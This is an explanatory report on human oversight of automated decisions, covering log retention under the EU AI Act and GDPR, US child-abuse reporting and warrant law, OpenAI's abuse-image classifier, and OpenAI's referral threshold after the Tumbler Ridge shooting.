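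This right to an explanation applies to solely automated decisions. If a reviewer really makes the decision, the applicant may have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people affected by significant decisions a right to learn what role a high-risk system played. Reviewers who use an outside score should therefore find out which data lowered it, so they can check those data and answer the applicant.

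### A loan refused in January and a complaint in September

Suppose a furniture chain sells on credit and isn't a regulated financial institution. It uses a new scoring system that falls under the AI Act. On 14 January 2028 it refuses credit to Nadia, who scored 540 and needed 600. An employee confirms the refusal before the chain sends it. The log contains her data, the score, the version of the model, the employee's name and the files the employee opened. The chain deletes the log on 14 July, six months later.

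In August Nadia finds that her credit file contains a missed payment by someone with the same name. The credit agency corrects the file, and on 20 September she complains to the chain. It scores her again and gets 630. She can now have the credit, but the new score doesn't explain the refusal in January. The chain updated its model in June, and Nadia has had a pay rise since January, so either could account for the difference.

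| Question | If the chain deleted the log | If the chain still has the log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the missed payment lower her score? | Nobody can tell | The stored data and model version allow a test |
| Did the employee open her file? | Only the employee may remember | The log lists the opened files |
| Was the reason in the refusal letter the real one? | Nobody can check | The chain can compare it with the stored data |
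| Did the same kind of error affect others? | The chain can't search January's cases | The chain can look for similar refusals |

The deletion also harms the chain, which must be able to show that it handled Nadia's data lawfully. It can't accurately explain to her what it "actually applied" if it no longer knows. Nor can it rely on the six-month rule alone, because six months is the minimum and the Act requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose. A company whose customers have a year to complain would find it hard to justify deleting the evidence after six months.

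If customers have 12 months to complain, the chain could keep each log for 13 months. The extra month would give it time to register a complaint and stop the deletion. Nadia's log would then be kept until 14 February 2029, and her complaint in September would extend this until the dispute was over. In general, if customers have C months to complain and the organisation needs m months to register a complaint, it should keep the log for at least C + m months, or six months if that is longer.

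Longer storage puts more people's data at risk. With 1,000 applications a month, the chain would hold about 13,000 logs instead of 6,000. If customers had six years to complain, it would hold 73,000. Keeping a full log of every click for that long would be hard to justify, but a short record of the data used, the score, the model version and the employee's reason might be enough. The chain could also have sent Nadia the main data with the refusal. She would then have had the evidence in January and might have noticed the mistake while the full log still existed.

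Real disputes can last much longer than this one. OQ complained to the Hessian authority in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled more than five years later. By then SCHUFA had erased the disputed score, and it argued that the Court therefore had no reason to answer the German court's questions, but the Court answered them.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR's rules on data minimisation and storage limitation after leaving the EU, but it has changed the rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, such as credit scoring. Ministers can specify by regulation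 what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

Under the regulator's guidance, which was still a draft in late 2026, a review counts as meaningful human involvement only if it happens before the decision takes effect. If an employee at a British lender checks an applicant's payslips and can approve the loan before the decision letter goes out, the involvement is probably meaningful. If the employee checks only one refusal in 20, the other 19 are solely automated.

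In the EU, a solely automated refusal is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. In Britain, it is generally lawful if the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A British lender that wrongly describes a reviewer's quick signature as meaningful human involvement may therefore deprive the applicant of these safeguards. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it.

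### Criticisms and replies

The AI Act's duty on automation bias may be hard to enforce. According to *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the law focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can display an on-screen warning, but it can't stop a lender from giving each employee 30 seconds per file. Defenders of the broad wording usually argue that the same article has to work for border checks, hiring and loans, so technical standards and guidelines must supply the details. The standards were late, which was one reason for postponing the Act's duties. Spain's AI supervisor has already published a *Human oversight guideline* (AESIA), and the Omnibus requires the Commission to cover deployers' duties in its own guidelines. The guidelines would help most if they explained how deployers could measure oversight, for instance by planting known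 errors in the queue.

Other critics doubt that human oversight works at all. Johannes Walter, a researcher at Germany's ZEW institute, complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat it as a "panacea". The bulk signatures by insurance doctors show how little a required reviewer may do. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a forum post, supports researcher Ben Green's proposal to require institutions to justify a system, evaluate it and get democratic approval for it.

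Article 27 of the AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires public bodies and companies that use AI for credit scoring, among others, to assess the risks to people's rights before first using a high-risk system. They must describe the oversight and the complaint procedure, and send the results to a supervisory authority. But describing oversight doesn't show that it works. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisation chart isn't enough either, and recommends recording who the reviewer is, what they may decide, when they must intervene and what happened when the system went wrong.

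Companies also object to the cost, and the EU partly agreed. The Omnibus cites the risk of much higher costs as a reason for the delay and lets smaller companies use simpler documentation. Because of the delay, people rejected by a credit or hiring system have to wait 16 months longer for the minimum retention period to apply, though they keep their rights under the GDPR.

Logs also create a privacy risk, because they collect income, debts and suspicions in one place. An organisation can reduce this risk by storing names separately and deleting details in stages. It should also protect the log against tampering, since it could otherwise alter the evidence before a complaint reaches a court. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that Article 12 doesn't require tamper-proof logs, and argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have changed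 it unnoticed. The writer, who is developing a tool for signing logs, overstates the case, since other records may confirm what an ordinary log contains. But the organisation can protect its log at little expense, and with little extra personal data, by depositing a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log with an outsider, who can later help show whether anyone has changed it.

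## Reports of child abuse that police cannot use

In the United States, companies send millions of reports of child sexual abuse material a year, and many contain too little information for the police to act on. A detective may also need a warrant to open a reported file if there is no record that a company employee looked at it.

### From the detector to a detective

US law requires a company that learns of an apparent case of child abuse material to report it to the CyberTipline, which the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) has run since 1998. The law doesn't require the company to search its users' files for such material, and it leaves the company largely free to choose which details to include in a report.

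Companies find copies of known material by hash matching. Software computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each uploaded file and compares it with the hashes of files that people have already identified as illegal. To find new material, companies use classifiers, which estimate from an image's content how likely it is to be illegal. OpenAI uses both methods. An employee may look at a flagged file before the company reports it, but the company can also send the report without a human check.

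In *United States v. Johnson* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes one case from beginning to end. In October 2020, Google's software flagged videos in Stephen Johnson's online storage and sent 19 reports to NCMEC. NCMEC's computers added the results of an automated search and forwarded everything to a regional police task force, which passed the case to the police in Washington, D.C. Detective Thomas Sullivan read the reports in December. According to the reports, no Google employee had viewed any of the roughly 220 files listed, so Sullivan was apparently the first person in this chain to open any.

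In other cases, NCMEC analysts examine the files and label them with details such as the children's estimated ages, which helps the police decide what to read first. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, staff labelled 14.6 million files that year, and software now recognises those files when they appear in new reports. This saves staff a lot of repeated viewing, because fewer than half of the images companies sent in 2025 were unique. NCMEC marked more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

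### The "File Viewed by Company" box

A company can use the "File Viewed by Company" box on the report form to show that an employee has looked at a file. In a Montana case published by FindLaw, Instagram indicated that it had viewed both files in one of its reports.

Police need to know this because of the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which generally requires the government to get a warrant before searching something that a person can reasonably expect to be private. The amendment doesn't restrict private companies. Under the private-search doctrine, police can examine a file without a warrant if a company has already examined it, as long as they learn nothing that the company hadn't already learned. In the leading Supreme Court case, from 1984, FedEx employees had opened a parcel before law enforcement officers looked inside.

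The rule is fairly easy to apply when an employee has seen the file. DLG Learning Center describes a case in which courts let prosecutors use reported content that a Facebook employee had reviewed. Federal appeals courts disagree about files that only software has examined. An exact hash match makes it almost certain that the file is a copy of one somebody at the company once viewed, so police arguably learn nothing new by opening it. But nobody at the company has opened this user's file, and a detective learns more from watching a video than from knowing that two hashes match.

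| Federal appeals court | Case | Do police need a warrant to open an exact match that no employee has viewed? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | *Reddick*, 2018 | No |
| Sixth Circuit | *Miller*, 2020 | No |
| Ninth Circuit | *Wilson*, 2021 | Yes |
| Second Circuit | *Maher*, 2024 | Yes |
| Fourth Circuit | *Lowers*, 2026 | Yes |
| D.C. Circuit | *Johnson*, 2026 | Not decided |

A federal appeals court's ruling binds only the lower federal courts in its region. A federal court in Texas may therefore accept a search that one in California would find unlawful. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit overturned a conviction in a case where Google had reported four email attachments that none of its employees had opened.

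In *Lowers*, Google had matched 156 files in one account. Wallentine's *Your Google Drive Is Not an Open File Cabinet* explains that Google employees had viewed some of the files but not most. The law firm ZwillGen points out that, under this ruling, people keep their constitutional protection against the government even when they accept terms of service that allow a company to scan their files.

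A conviction can stand even if police first opened reported files without a warrant. In *Johnson*, the detective opened three or four files without one and planned to use what he saw to get a warrant for the whole account. A prosecutor told him to apply first for a warrant to view the reported files. The magistrate judge found enough grounds for a warrant but refused to sign it because he thought the police didn't need one. The detective then opened all the files. The D.C. Circuit upheld Johnson's conviction in July 2026. It assumed that the first look had been unlawful, but found that the judge had independently given the police access and that the detective had relied on the judge in good faith.

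The D.C. Circuit left the main question open partly because Google's software also flags altered copies and videos that contain only part of a known video. Nobody had established that Johnson's files were exact copies, and the D.C. Circuit knew of no court that had applied the private-search doctrine to an inexact match.

Having an employee view files first can save the police a lot of time. For example, if an employee needs one minute to view a file and a detective needs four hours to get a warrant, viewing 1,000 files takes about 17 hours. This saves time overall if it spares the police more than four warrants. The saving is smaller if one warrant covers many files. The company also pays for work that benefits the police, and viewing this material every day can harm an employee's mental health.

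NCMEC can't simply tell companies to view every file. In *Ackerman* (2016, listed in Phoebus's 2026 *NCMEC CyberTipline Reports and the Fourth Amendment*), the Tenth Circuit treated NCMEC as a government entity, so its staff may need a warrant too. The ruling also creates a risk for companies, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*. If NCMEC told them what to look for, a court might treat them as government agents, and their searches could then violate the Fourth Amendment. NCMEC has therefore been reluctant even to put good practice in writing, and employees new to the work have had to learn it from other companies.

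These findings come from *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024), which is based on interviews with people at platforms, NCMEC and police agencies. At the time, platforms often didn't indicate on the report form whether anyone had viewed a file. When that box is empty, police can't tell whether nobody viewed the file or an employee did and forgot to record it. In the second case, they may spend hours getting a warrant they don't need. Requiring a "yes" or "no" on the form would prevent this with almost no extra work.

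### What companies sent in 2025

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, about 99% of them from companies. It calls a report a "referral" if the company gave the police enough information, which usually includes details about the user, the imagery and a possible location. It calls a report "informational" if the company gave too little, or if the imagery has spread so widely that NCMEC has already received it many times.

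NCMEC counted more than 18.8 million referrals and more than 4.5 million informational reports. The two categories add up to two million more than the number of reports it received, and NCMEC doesn't explain the difference. Referrals made up 81% of the combined total, or 88% of the reports received. Police could not necessarily use all of these referrals, because the label is based on what the company sent, regardless of what an investigator managed to do with it. A referral can consist of files that a detective needs a warrant to open.

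In more than 10% of the companies' reports, NCMEC couldn't determine where the offence had happened. It makes these reports available to federal agencies but can't send them to the local police. Most of the other reports concerned users abroad. About 1.9 million came from an identifiable US state, or about 85 a day for each of the country's 61 specialised task forces. At five minutes per report, one investigator would need a full working day to read a task force's reports from a single day.

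Amazon AI Services sent NCMEC more than 1.1 million reports, none of which contained actionable information about an offender or a victim. The reports concerned files Amazon had found in data it obtained from outside sources to train AI models. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, says that Amazon's software had matched the files to known abuse material and that, according to Amazon, none of it was AI-generated. *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, published by the technology site Engadget, reports that Amazon told the site it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that its reports would lack the information needed to act on them.

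Amazon probably had no customer to name, because these files weren't uploaded to a customer's account. But a record of the web address Amazon copied each file from could have helped NCMEC ask the website to remove it. If none of Amazon's reports contained a location, they made up as much as half of the 10% of reports that lacked one.

Amazon's reports also made the growth of AI-generated abuse material look much faster than it was. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) gives NCMEC's counts of AI-related reports as 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. NCMEC's final count for 2025 was 1.5 million, but only about 182,000 of those reports involved people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* attributes the confusion to the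 reporting form, which did not distinguish old images found in training data from newly generated ones. NCMEC said it was updating the reporting system.

NCMEC named 12 companies that each made at least 100 reports in 2025, with more than half of each company's reports lacking enough information to establish a location. In the first months of 2026, NCMEC saw significant improvements from three of them, Amazon AI Services, the dating app Grindr and Elon Musk's company X.AI. Their reports led to more usable referrals or requests that a website remove the material, but NCMEC didn't say how many more.

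### A year to investigate instead of 90 days

Part of the growth in reports comes from the REPORT Act, which Congress passed in 2024. Companies already had to report abuse material, and the Act also requires them to report child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which an adult contacts a child to commit a sexual offence. Reports of enticement rose by 158% in 2025, to 1.4 million, and reports of trafficking rose by 323%. NCMEC attributes the increases at least partly to the new duty, so they are poor evidence that the crimes became more common.

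The Act also raised the fines for companies that knowingly fail to report. The law sets no fine for reporting too much in good faith, so a cautious company has a reason to send doubtful cases and leave the police to sort them.

The most useful change for investigators is that companies must now preserve the material they report for a year, up from 90 days. This requirement is similar to a legal hold, except that it starts automatically and has a fixed end.

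The old 90-day period was often too short because it began when the company sent the report, long before a detective read it. In the Montana case, Instagram sent a report on 4 November 2019, and NCMEC passed it on 32 days later. If the report had then waited two months for an investigator, the 90 days would have run out before anyone started work. A detective also needs time to get a warrant for other material from the account, such as messages that could identify a victim, before the company deletes it.

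*Johnson* shows how long even a successful investigation can take. The detective read the reports about two months after Google's software sent them, then had to resolve the warrant question. The police searched Johnson's home in October 2021, a year after the first flags.

The REPORT Act's longer preservation period doesn't cover evidence held by other companies. A report may contain only an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. To find the household, the police must ask the internet provider which customer was using that address at the time. The Act doesn't require the provider to keep those records for a year, so if a report waits eight months, the provider may already have deleted them. The Act also requires companies to preserve material from people whom their software wrongly reported.

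### Meta's "junk" tips

In 2026 an investigator testified in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that many of the company's tips were "junk". Investigators found that other tips had missing or redacted images or text. Such a tip is of little use if the redacted part is the evidence of the crime.

Meta replied that it had helped the police for years, responded quickly to emergency requests and labelled urgent tips. It also helped NCMEC develop the system police agencies use to receive and sort reports. This doesn't contradict the testimony, because a company can respond quickly in emergencies and still send many useless tips. NCMEC could settle the matter by asking the police what they were able to do with a random sample of each company's reports, including those they closed without action.

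ThreatCluster reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee is investigating eight companies, including Meta and the games platform Roblox, over reports that lacked essential details. Together, the eight companies had submitted about 17 million reports.

Meta is also replacing human content reviewers with language models. When it announced the change in March 2026, it said people would still play a key part in the most serious decisions, such as reports to the police. If it keeps to this, an employee might still view the files in those cases. But a person can approve a report by reading a model's summary without opening the file, much as Cigna's doctors could sign refusals without opening the patient's record.

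A language model's review probably wouldn't justify ticking the box. Some courts require a warrant for a hash match even though an employee once viewed an identical file. When a model assesses a new image, an employee may never have viewed an identical one. However, a model can describe what it found, while a hash match only links the file to an earlier one. An accurate description could help a detective get a warrant, but the detective would still have to apply for it. Replacing reviewers with models could therefore save Meta money and spare people from seeing the material, but give the police more work on each case.

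### OpenAI's image classifier

In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that looks for new abuse images, including AI-generated ones, and offered it free to approved organisations. NCMEC helped train and test it. The classifier gives each image risk scores, which reviewers can use to decide what to look at first.

OpenAI compared its new image classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images and still catch about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* describes the 48% as a reduction in images that need review.

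False alarms would fall by a larger percentage than total flags. Suppose the old tool flags 1,000 images, 200 of them abusive, and the new one flags 520, including the same 200. False alarms fall from 800 to 320, or by 60%, and precision rises from 20% to 38%. This agrees with OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse, since 1 divided by 0.52 is 1.9. The 200 is invented, but precision would rise by the same factor for any number from 1 to 520.

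Other companies' early results are hard to compare because each measured something different. At fal, which hosts AI models, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags were new abuse material. The video company invideo AI said that one flagged case in four led to a ban. That rate does not measure precision, because a company may remove an image without banning the user.

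Human review is especially important for this kind of detector. The courts that excuse the police from getting a warrant rely on an exact match with a file somebody has already viewed, and a new image has no match. Unless an employee looks at it, the police will probably need a warrant anywhere in the country. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), an organisation must have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC before it can use the classifier. ROOST, a nonprofit developer of safety software, offers a free program that does both. The organisation should also record in the report which files its staff have viewed.

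Reviewers can't correct the classifier's misses, because those images never reach their queue. OpenAI published the classifier's sensitivity for different groups in a model card, which describes how a model was trained and how well it works. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the main signal caught about 61% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It missed about 39% of the images in the first group and 10% to 16% in the others. If real uploads resemble the test images, this signal is two and a half to four times as likely to miss abuse of Black children.

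Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the figures and call on it to find the cause and show improvement. Developers of competing classifiers haven't published model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether their products do better. In the meantime, a platform could flag images at a lower risk score. That would catch more abuse, but also add false alarms and use up some of the reviewing time the new classifier saves.

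## A flagged ChatGPT account and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

US law requires OpenAI to report child abuse material, but the company uses its own criteria to decide when to warn the police that a user may be planning violence. In June 2025 it decided, based on those criteria, not to call the police about an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

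### From the flag to the shooting

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system had detected the account and that people had then reviewed it. The reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI closed the account that month but found no "credible and imminent planning". Its threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*.

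After the shooting, OpenAI employees contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. Once the attacker's name was public, the company discovered that she had used a second account, and it told the police about that too.

The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence and that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. Some wanted to, but the company's leaders decided against it. Mother Jones later reported that OpenAI had closed the account over talk of attacking a famous shopping mall, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. If so, the reviewers had read about a specific target, though not the school.

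Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026) reports that the people suing OpenAI allege that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province makes a similar allegation in its own lawsuit and alleges that OpenAI's leaders refused because the case did not meet a "higher threshold". No court has ruled on these allegations.

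### Where the review broke down

Software flagged the account, and people read the conversations about eight months before the attack. If the plaintiffs are right, the reviewers also reached the conclusion that should have led to a call to the police, but they could only recommend one. Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, told a British public inquiry into the 2024 Southport murders that experts in the legal team make these judgements, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*.

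Leaving the final decision to a small group keeps the standard consistent and prevents one alarmed reviewer from sending armed police to a stranger's home. But the group may see less of the conversation than the reviewers did, and it may consider factors unrelated to the risk. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that plaintiffs accuse the company's executives of putting its public image first. OpenAI could make the influence of unrelated factors easier to detect by logging the reviewers' recommendation next to the final decision, with the reasons for any difference.

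The disagreement went beyond this one account. According to a later Wall Street Journal report, summarised by the Indian news site Mint, staff from several departments met in summer 2025 and discussed roughly ten cases to settle the criteria for referrals. The investigations team wanted to notify the authorities far more often than the company's usual 15 to 30 times a year. The legal team argued for more privacy, reportedly echoing views that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had expressed internally.

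The threshold was also hard to reconcile with the ban. A threat can become imminent months after a reviewer first reads about it, so a company that waits for imminence has to keep watching. By closing the account, OpenAI lost the chance to see later conversations there that might have justified a referral. Van Rootselaar used a second account, which OpenAI connected with the first only after the shooting, although it had a system for recognising people it had banned. Leaving the first account open would have been risky too, because ChatGPT might have gone on discussing violence with her. When a company closes an account over violence, it should therefore decide whether to contact the police on the assumption that it will not have a later opportunity.

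British Columbia says OpenAI had the user's name, email address, IP addresses and approximate location for both accounts. That might have been enough to link the accounts, since only about 2,400 people live in Tumbler Ridge. But a location based on an IP address can be far off in a rural area, and blocking everyone who resembles a banned user would shut out some innocent people.

Linking the accounts might not have revealed the plan. OpenAI's lawyers say none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. They also say use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. This drop is weak evidence of lower risk, because a person who has finished planning an attack may have less to ask.

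### Arguments for a high and a low threshold

OpenAI's main arguments for a high threshold are privacy and the harm that an unnecessary police visit can do, such as the distress to a young person and their family when officers arrive unannounced. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, adds that making chatbot companies legally responsible for reporting what users privately write would encourage more corporate surveillance. People with violent thoughts might also stop mentioning them to a chatbot, which could then no longer direct them to help.

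However, someone planning an attack may never tell ChatGPT the target, the weapon or the date. A threshold that depends on such details will miss people who are careful or who plan elsewhere. The police can also check things OpenAI's reviewers can't, such as whether the person owns a gun.

One case in The Wall Street Journal's report can be used to argue for or against telling the police. A teenager in Texas role-played school shootings with ChatGPT and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI did not tell the police, and employees knew of no violence by him afterwards. He may never have intended any, in which case a police visit would have frightened his family needlessly. But many people would want the police to check on a boy who had sent those pictures, and the absence of violence in one case doesn't show that the risk was low.

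### Why most referrals would be false alarms

Very few users are attackers. The Southport inquiry reviewed a list of just over 30 mass-casualty cases involving AI, across eleven models. ChatGPT alone has hundreds of millions of users. The list is probably incomplete, but even a hundred times as many attackers would be a tiny share of users.

In an example with invented figures, OpenAI's software flags 100,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of them belong to people who will attack someone. A very good reviewer refers nine of the ten to the police, but also wrongly refers 1% of the other 99,990 users, or about 1,000 people. More than 99% of the referrals are therefore false alarms. For half of the referrals to be correct, the reviewer would have to catch the same nine attackers while misjudging only about one in 11,000 harmless users.

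A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attackers. In the table, the low threshold gives the results above, and the high one catches three attackers and wrongly flags 0.02% of other users.

| Threshold | Attackers referred | Other people referred | Share of referrals that concern an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 of 10 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| High | 3 of 10 | 20 | 13% |

Lowering the threshold catches six more attackers and adds 980 false alarms, or about 163 for each extra attacker. Whether this is worthwhile depends on two numbers. Let V be the number of needless police visits that would together do as much harm as one attack, and let q be the chance that the police stop an attack after a warning. If a user has a probability p of being an attacker, a referral does more good than harm on average when

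p × q × V > 1 − p

which is the same as p > 1 ÷ (1 + qV).

If V is 1,000 and the police stop one attack in five, a referral is justified when p is above about 0.5%. Of the 986 people who would be referred only under the low threshold, six (0.6%) are attackers, so the low threshold is barely worthwhile. If the police stop only one attack in ten, p must exceed about 1%, and the high threshold is better. But many people would consider an attack that kills eight people much worse than 1,000 needless visits. If V is 10,000, the low threshold is better whether the police stop one attack in five or one in ten.

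A low threshold can therefore be justified even if a large majority of referrals are false alarms. The case against it is stronger if needless visits often do serious harm, which lowers V, or if the police can rarely prevent anything, which lowers q. More referrals can also lower q if they arrive faster than officers can look into them, as already happens with automated reports of child abuse.

Police can raise the odds by combining a referral with their own records. Local police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*. OpenAI's reviewers presumably didn't know this, and the police didn't know about her ChatGPT conversations.

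Suppose the police had previously removed guns from the homes of 20% of attackers and 0.5% of the other people referred. Under the low threshold, police records would then identify about two of the nine attackers and five of the 1,000 others. Officers could visit those seven people first, each of whom would have roughly a one in four chance of being an attacker. They would still have to decide what to do about the remaining 1,000 or so people with no such record, including the other seven attackers.

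This makes a call about Van Rootselaar look more valuable than a typical referral, but it doesn't prove British Columbia's claim that one phone call could have prevented the shooting. The police already had reasons for concern and had acted on them, and nobody knows what they would have done with the conversations.

### New criteria and more referrals

O'Leary told the minister that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible in the months before the letter. A case can now qualify even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today. OpenAI also promised a direct contact point for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at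 which its software flags possible violence.

The statement about the account is weak evidence for the new criteria, because OpenAI made it after the killings. A better test would give reviewers who don't know the outcomes a mix of old cases, including some that ended in violence. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March, Solomon asked Altman to have OpenAI reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the RCMP. Such a reassessment could have served as this test if OpenAI had hidden the original decisions from the reviewers.

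OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the revised process. Trained reviewers look at a flagged conversation in context, including the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case to a more detailed investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police if the risk to others seems imminent and credible. The wording of this threshold is nearly unchanged, but the company now interprets it more broadly. Users can appeal a ban.

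OpenAI has also added steps between a ban and a call to the police. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that since July parents with linked accounts have received an alert if the company deactivates their teenager's account over violence. Under changes announced on 30 October, ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation if someone keeps fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. An alert to a parent is less intrusive than a police visit, but it helps only if the accounts are linked and the parent can respond. It could also make matters worse if the parent is the person at risk.

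In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The earlier rate was reportedly 15 to 30 a year, or about four to eight a quarter, so referrals seem to have risen at least 25-fold. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure comes from unnamed sources who may have counted differently. The lower threshold is the most obvious explanation for the rise, but more users, more sensitive software or more violent conversations could also have contributed.

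### What the number of referrals leaves out

OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company didn't disclose which countries received them, how many concerned threats to specific people, or how many led to arrests or charges. A referral counts toward the total whether police read it and close it or find a loaded gun and a written plan.

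OpenAI linked to two news reports as examples, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information about the farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. Police held him for 54 days, and he left custody on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. He was therefore arrested around 20 June, before the third quarter began, so this referral was not one of the 200 from that quarter.

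The farmer denies guilt through his lawyer, who argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, police can't tell whether a user introduced a violent idea or was continuing a story that ChatGPT had suggested, so OpenAI should send both sides of the relevant conversation.

Even an arrest doesn't show that a referral prevented an attack, because some people who make plans never carry them out. The police can record more direct evidence of danger, such as whether the person had a weapon, had chosen a victim or had started preparing. If every force sent OpenAI a short form with these facts, the company could calculate how often its referrals revealed a serious danger. It would also have to search its old flags after each known attack, as it did after Tumbler Ridge, to find attackers it had flagged but decided not to refer.

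OpenAI already publishes more exact figures on other contacts with the authorities. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American child protection centre NCMEC in the first half of 2026, along with 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. Emergency requests differ from referrals because the authorities initiate them.

The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, with updates every six months. It has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data" on how well its safeguards work. As Rijo notes, it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of banned accounts. The most useful addition would be the outcomes of referrals, including visits where police found nothing.

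In February, Solomon told BetaKit that the government had not yet met Google, Meta or Anthropic about how they escalate such cases, but intended to (*Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*). Figures from several companies would help show whether OpenAI refers an unusual number of users for its size.

### The lawsuits and the chat logs

The first seven lawsuits over the shooting were filed in a US court on 29 April 2026. One is on behalf of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old seriously injured in the shooting (Michigan Public, 2026). Altman had apologised that month for not alerting the police, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. Thirty more people who were present at the shooting sued on 2 September. Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for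 new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

British Columbia and the local school district sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 21 September, alleging negligence, a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". They want compensation, including the cost of a new school, as well as the shooter's chat logs and changes to ChatGPT. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to show the logs to provincial officials, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The company had given the logs to the RCMP.

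By mid-November there were 41 lawsuits, and OpenAI asked the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, to dismiss them all. It argues that the US Constitution protects chatbot conversations as free speech, that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, and that it had no duty to warn the police. California law can require psychotherapists to protect people whom a patient threatens. One plaintiff, whose wife died in the shooting, wants the court to apply a similar duty to OpenAI, which replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist. A therapist usually knows the patient and is professionally trained to judge risk, while a reviewer at OpenAI has only text from a stranger. But OpenAI had assigned people to assess this very risk, and the plaintiffs say those people recognised it.

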